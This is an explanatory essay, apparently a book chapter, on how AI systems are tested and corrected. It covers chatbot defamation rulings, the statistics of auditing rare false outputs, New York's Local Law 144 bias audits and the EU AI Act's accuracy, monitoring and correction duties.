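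Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI over a false statement ChatGPT produced when a journalist asked it to summarise a lawsuit. The summary falsely said that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group as its treasurer, a post he had never held. In May 2025 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had given warnings and the journalist had quickly discovered that the output was untrue. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and had no damages he could recover.

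That reasoning fits a sceptical journalist better than an employer who looks up a job applicant and never mentions what the chatbot wrote. It also would not have helped Holmen much, because he was the one who read the story.

A year later, on 28 May 2026, a German regional court reached a very different result, holding Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). The overviews had linked two publishing companies to scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the overviews accused one of the companies of running subscription traps under shifting names. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content, not as search results, so Google could not use the protection that EU law gives to companies that host or find other people's material. According to PPC Land, the judges were concerned that victims would otherwise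 have no legal remedy.

In 2009 an English judge had decided a similar dispute the other way. Google's search page had attached words such as "scam" to a company's services, and the judge held that Google was not the publisher because the process was fully automatic. He observed that Google could not press a button to stop the words from reappearing. Binns and Edwards doubt that this precedent still carries much weight, because companies design and tune such systems carefully and for profit.

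The Munich decision is an interim injunction, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The claimants were companies, so the court applied the German law on business reputation and did not have to decide what the GDPR requires. The order forbids Google to repeat the claims. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000, and the court can also order detention. The ban gives Google a strong reason to act quickly, and the quickest response is a filter. A publisher might then find, as Bernklau did, that the system no longer mentions it.

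### Why one report is hard to reproduce

A person who reports a false statement often can't make it appear again. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. The answer may also change with the question's wording or language, the pages a search finds, or the chatbot's memory of the user's earlier chats. The company may also have replaced the model since. A saved copy of the conversation shows that the statement appeared once, but not how often other people see it.

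If a falsehood appears in a share p of answers, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

It takes 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a falsehood that appears in 2% of answers. An employee who tries the question 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong and closing the complaint. Checking a repair takes even more attempts. If the falsehood doesn't appear in 300 attempts, its true rate could still be about 1%.

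### Testing many names

Magnussen and Böhme found very few documented cases, many of which involved a legal complaint or a complaint to the provider. They call for a public database of errors and for dedicated benchmarks. They argue that these benchmarks should distinguish errors the model introduces from errors it copies from a source, because a model that accurately repeats a wrong web page needs a different fix.

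An auditor could start with 1,000 volunteers who let their names be tested and supply the facts to check against. Most should be private individuals, because training data contains the least about them. The sample should also include court reporters, lawyers and whistleblowers, whose names often appear next to other people's crimes, and people who share a name with someone notorious. Asking about each person in ten wordings, 20 times per wording, would produce 200,000 answers, with web search turned on for half of them.

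Nobody can read that many answers, so a second model would have to pick out the serious allegations. Suppose 200 answers contain a serious false allegation, and the checking model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 180 answers correctly and 1,998 wrongly, so about 92% of the flags would be mistakes. A small team could still read the roughly 2,200 flagged answers, and the volunteers could settle any doubtful ones.

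The number of people matters more than the number of answers. If the 200 false allegations all concerned three of 1,000 volunteers, the auditor would have learned a lot about those three but would know only roughly how common the problem is, because that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one and nine in 1,000.

After a correction, the auditor should repeat the test with new wordings, and with some new volunteers in case the developer has fixed only the names on the list. The second test should include true facts about the volunteers and questions about their namesakes, to check whether the correction has made other answers worse. It should also count refusals, because a chatbot that declined to discuss anyone, as Copilot declined to discuss Bernklau, would make no false statements about people.

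## Legal duties to test and correct in New York and the EU

Researchers audited the hospital cost model and the first face analysis products on their own initiative, and the companies that made them were free to ignore the results. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring tools tested every year, but it doesn't require them to fix any problems found. The European Union's AI Act requires both testing and correction, though its main duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027.

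### New York's yearly bias audit

New York's Local Law 144 applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation about a candidate for a job or promotion. The output must "substantially assist or replace" the employer's judgement, according to the definition quoted in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023). A program that ranks CVs could qualify, but an employer might argue that it doesn't because its recruiters hardly look at the ranking.

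New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out the detailed rules. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, the results are public, and candidates have received notice.

The main result is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

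If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination.

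The impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people across groups, so neither a low nor a high ratio shows whether the tool judged candidates correctly. Suppose 40 of the 100 women could do the job well. The tool might advance those 40, or 40 of the other 60, and the impact ratio would be 0.8 either way. An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job, and the audit is practical because it doesn't require this information.

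For tools that give scores, the auditor counts the people in each group who scored above the median. This can miss bias among the highest scores, which often matter most. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

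The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied as fully as one that publishes 1, and may keep using the tool. The employer doesn't have to find the cause, change the tool or test a fix. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, so a low ratio could help a rejected candidate who sues.

### What employers publish

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although more than 98% reportedly use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so these figures don't show how many companies broke it.

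An earlier study by Wright and others, which found 13 reports, called this problem "null compliance". Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. An employer with a poor result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the published results could be better than those of hiring tools in general.

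In Wright's sample, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because each report contains many ratios. The other 4% in Wright's earlier study amounts to about 15 ratios across 13 reports, an average of more than one per report.

Many of the published ratios are weak evidence of how a tool treats an employer's own candidates. In 16% of the reports, the auditor used test data instead of records of real hiring. Some auditors gave invented applicants random scores, so all groups would score about the same on average, whatever the real tool did. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably published results from the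 same analyses of HireVue tools.

Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. It can't exceed 1 if they compare every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, but 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of a second group and 42% of a third. The third group's ratio should be 0.70. If the auditor leaves the small group out of the comparison, the third group's ratio becomes 0.84, which is no longer below four-fifths.

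Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem. In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. If a group has A known applicants, of whom the tool selected S, and x applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate must be in this range:

S ÷ (A + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (S + x) ÷ (A + x)

Suppose another 50 applicants in the example of 100 men and 100 women didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%. The men's rate is 50%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

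Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants whose details are missing probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. Either figure is a good reason to distrust claims that a tool passed, particularly since one auditor made that claim when most applicants' details were missing.

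The yearly audits made it hard to tell whether a tool was improving. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some successors seemed to reuse data from the same period as the first audit, and employers often replaced the old report with the new one. Without a version number, readers couldn't tell whether a changed ratio came from a new model or from different applicants.

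### Balanced averages and biased jobs

A larger study shows how a tool can look fair on average while disadvantaging applicants for particular jobs. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports that Stanford researchers followed 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor. They applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately and found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the tool failed the rule for their group. If the tool had advanced them at the same rate as the most-favoured group, about 40,000 more applications would have moved forward.

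Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained that a model could select too many people from a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. These two errors can cancel out.

| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

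Local Law 144 allows auditors to pool different jobs, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 1.00, indicating parity between Black and White applicants, even if Black applicants for finance jobs had half the chance of being selected that White applicants had.

When auditors test each position separately, small samples can produce low impact ratios by chance. Suppose a tool advances 20% of all applicants without regard to race, and 50 Black applicants apply for a particular job. There is nearly a one in five chance that fewer than 16% of them will advance, which would put the impact ratio below 0.8. Auditors should therefore report whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, though for many jobs they won't have enough applicants to tell.

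### Enforcement and the case for disclosure

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city had found only one. The city had trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's summary, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Candidates can't report these violations if they don't know that a tool screened them.

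The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

There is a reasonable case for requiring disclosure without a pass mark. An employer that must reach a ratio of 0.8 could do so by advancing more candidates at random from the group with the lowest rate, without judging anyone more accurately. A low ratio can have several causes, and a court can examine them better than anyone could by applying a formula. Publishing results can also lead companies to improve their products without an order, as the rapid improvement in face analysis products after *Gender Shades* suggests. Even an early report of low compliance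 described the law as a significant step towards regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

This case depends on employers publishing comparable figures about the tools they use, which New York hasn't achieved. Employers there mostly choose whether and how they appear in the published figures, whereas the companies in *Gender Shades* had no say in the test.

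Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, support mandatory audits by professional auditors under government supervision. In their hypothetical example, customers complain about high insurance premiums in parts of a town. An auditor traces the problem to old accident data, plans a repair and checks it in later audits. Local Law 144 doesn't require any of those steps.

Discrimination law can provide the missing pressure to test and correct AI systems. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). In California, Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday over more than 100 job rejections, and according to Dunham, the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law. But a lawsuit can take years, and it can't begin until someone suspects the tool.

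### From accuracy to correction in the EU

The AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), imposes its strictest testing duties on systems classed as high-risk. These include tools that assess job applicants, determine eligibility for welfare or identify people from their faces, as well as many medical devices. General chatbots aren't on the list of high-risk uses, so most of these duties probably wouldn't cover ChatGPT's notes about its users or its false story about Holmen. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

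A high-risk system must automatically record events while it operates, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. With suitable logs, an investigator can learn what the system concluded about someone and when. But if a rejected applicant hears of a pattern of errors a year later, the log of her own case may already have been deleted.

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the accuracy rule, which requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy throughout a system's life. The instructions must state the level and the metrics the provider used, but the article sets no figure. The provider of a welfare model could therefore advertise a false positive rate of 10% and leave out a false discovery rate of 60%. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings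 in the same article.

The EU AI Act also contains a rule on feedback loops. If a system continues to learn after its release, its developers must eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and counteract any loops that remain. The rule would cover a sepsis model that learned continuously from patients treated after its alerts. It is less clear whether it covers a model that the developer retrains once a year and releases as a new version, although the alerts would spoil its training data in the same way.

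Deployers must monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider of what they find, as the European Commission's *Article 26* explains. If they have reason to think normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. This duty doesn't require police forces to share sensitive operational data, so a vendor of face recognition software might never learn about some of the wrong matches that officers discover.

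The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, a duty called post-market monitoring. A provider that has reason to think the system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This is the main difference from New York, where an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the system.

Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is usually 15 days after they learn of the incident. They must investigate it, and they must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

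Amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) make the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for overseeing some of these systems, including most of those built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect them, order corrections and impose fines, which may help when a single model causes errors in many countries.

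### One applicant's path to a model update

Suppose a hiring tool infers from a gap in Marta's CV that she left her profession for two years. In fact, she was on parental leave from a job she still held. The tool gives her a low score, and the employer rejects her.

The employer must tell Marta that it uses the tool. This notice doesn't reveal what the tool inferred about her, so she may have no reason to suspect a mistake. If the decision affects her significantly enough, the Act lets her ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. But the employer may know only that she scored 35 out of 100, because the vendor built the model.

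If Marta discovers the error, she can prove it with a letter from her old employer. Data protection law may also entitle her to have the record corrected. The employer she applied to might apologise and interview her without telling anyone else, which would solve her problem but not prevent the same error from affecting other parents.

Marta's case can lead to a model update only if it reaches the vendor. The employer has to pass on information "where relevant", and one misread CV may not seem relevant. Suppose 200 employers each receive three similar complaints a year. No single employer would see much of a pattern, but the vendor would have 600 complaints to examine if employers passed them all on, and 30 if they passed on 5%. Marta can also complain to the authority that supervises such tools, but the authority may also know only about her case.

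The vendor then has to find out how common the error is. Most people the tool misread will never learn why employers rejected them. The vendor could take a sample of CVs with parental-leave gaps, replace each gap with continuous employment, and check whether the scores rise. This would show whether the tool penalises parental leave, without requiring ground truth about job performance.

The duty to correct a system applies only when the system fails to comply with the Act. A confirmed error doesn't always show this, because a tool can be wrong about some people and still meet its stated level of accuracy. Marta's case would be stronger if the tool penalised many people for taking parental leave, because this would mostly affect women and might amount to sex discrimination.

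A major change to the model can require a new compliance assessment under the EU AI Act. Providers can avoid this for planned changes to a system that continues to learn, much as the FDA allows for medical devices. For hiring tools, the provider carries out the assessment itself. New York requires an independent auditor, so a reassessment in the EU could be less impartial than the initial audit in New York.

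The updated model may treat the next applicant correctly, but the Act doesn't require the vendor or the employers to find and reconsider everyone the old version misjudged. The employers will usually have filled the jobs by the time the model is updated.

### Permission to use sensitive data

An auditor often needs to know people's race, religion or health to find bias against them, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. Since July 2026 it has also covered their deployers, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where the bias is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. The exception allows this wider group to use the data but does not require them to look for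 bias.

The organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if it can show that other data, such as anonymised or synthetic records, wouldn't be enough. It must protect the sensitive data, limit their reuse, control who can see them, and record why it needed them. It may not give other parties access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

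These conditions protect people whose details could easily be misused, but they make independent testing harder. An outside auditor who can't see the records may have to rely on the organisation's totals, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. If a company deletes the data after deciding that retraining has corrected a bias, it will also have to collect sensitive data again to check whether the bias has returned. It would be safer to treat the bias as corrected only after a test on new people has confirmed it.

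The permission is also no use when nobody has collected the data, so a similar exception wouldn't have helped Britain's welfare department test its fraud model for racial differences.

### Later dates and older systems

The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
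| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data to detect bias |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for listed uses, such as hiring, welfare and face recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

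The EU's duties for hiring and welfare systems, originally due in August 2026, have been postponed, so there is no record yet of whether they lead to better models. The weaknesses of New York's law, by contrast, have had more than three years to emerge. The monitoring guidance, which replaces a compulsory template, might not appear until three months before providers of hiring tools have to comply.

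The high-risk rules will apply to older systems, such as a hiring tool put on the market before December 2027, only if their design later changes significantly. The company can supply the same tool to new customers without meeting those rules. This gives it a reason not to correct a serious fault, since a significant redesign would bring the tool under the full set of duties. A small change, such as a different threshold, might not count as significant, so companies may prefer small changes even when the model needs retraining. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

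### Finding the systems to test

These duties have no effect on a system if its owner doesn't recognise that it is covered. California's state agencies report each year to the state's technology department on their use of high-risk automated decision systems. They reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, including some they had failed to report the year before, according to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026). Anyone using the 2025 inventory to choose systems to audit would have found none.

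New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city said its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. The increase could mean that agencies are using more AI or reporting it more fully, and the total alone doesn't show which. Checking purchasing records and asking a sample of staff what software they use would help find unreported tools.

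The AI Act gives public authorities a stronger incentive to check. They must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, and if they find that the provider hasn't registered a system, they must not use it. But an authority could still overlook a scoring program that its staff have used for years and don't think of as AI.
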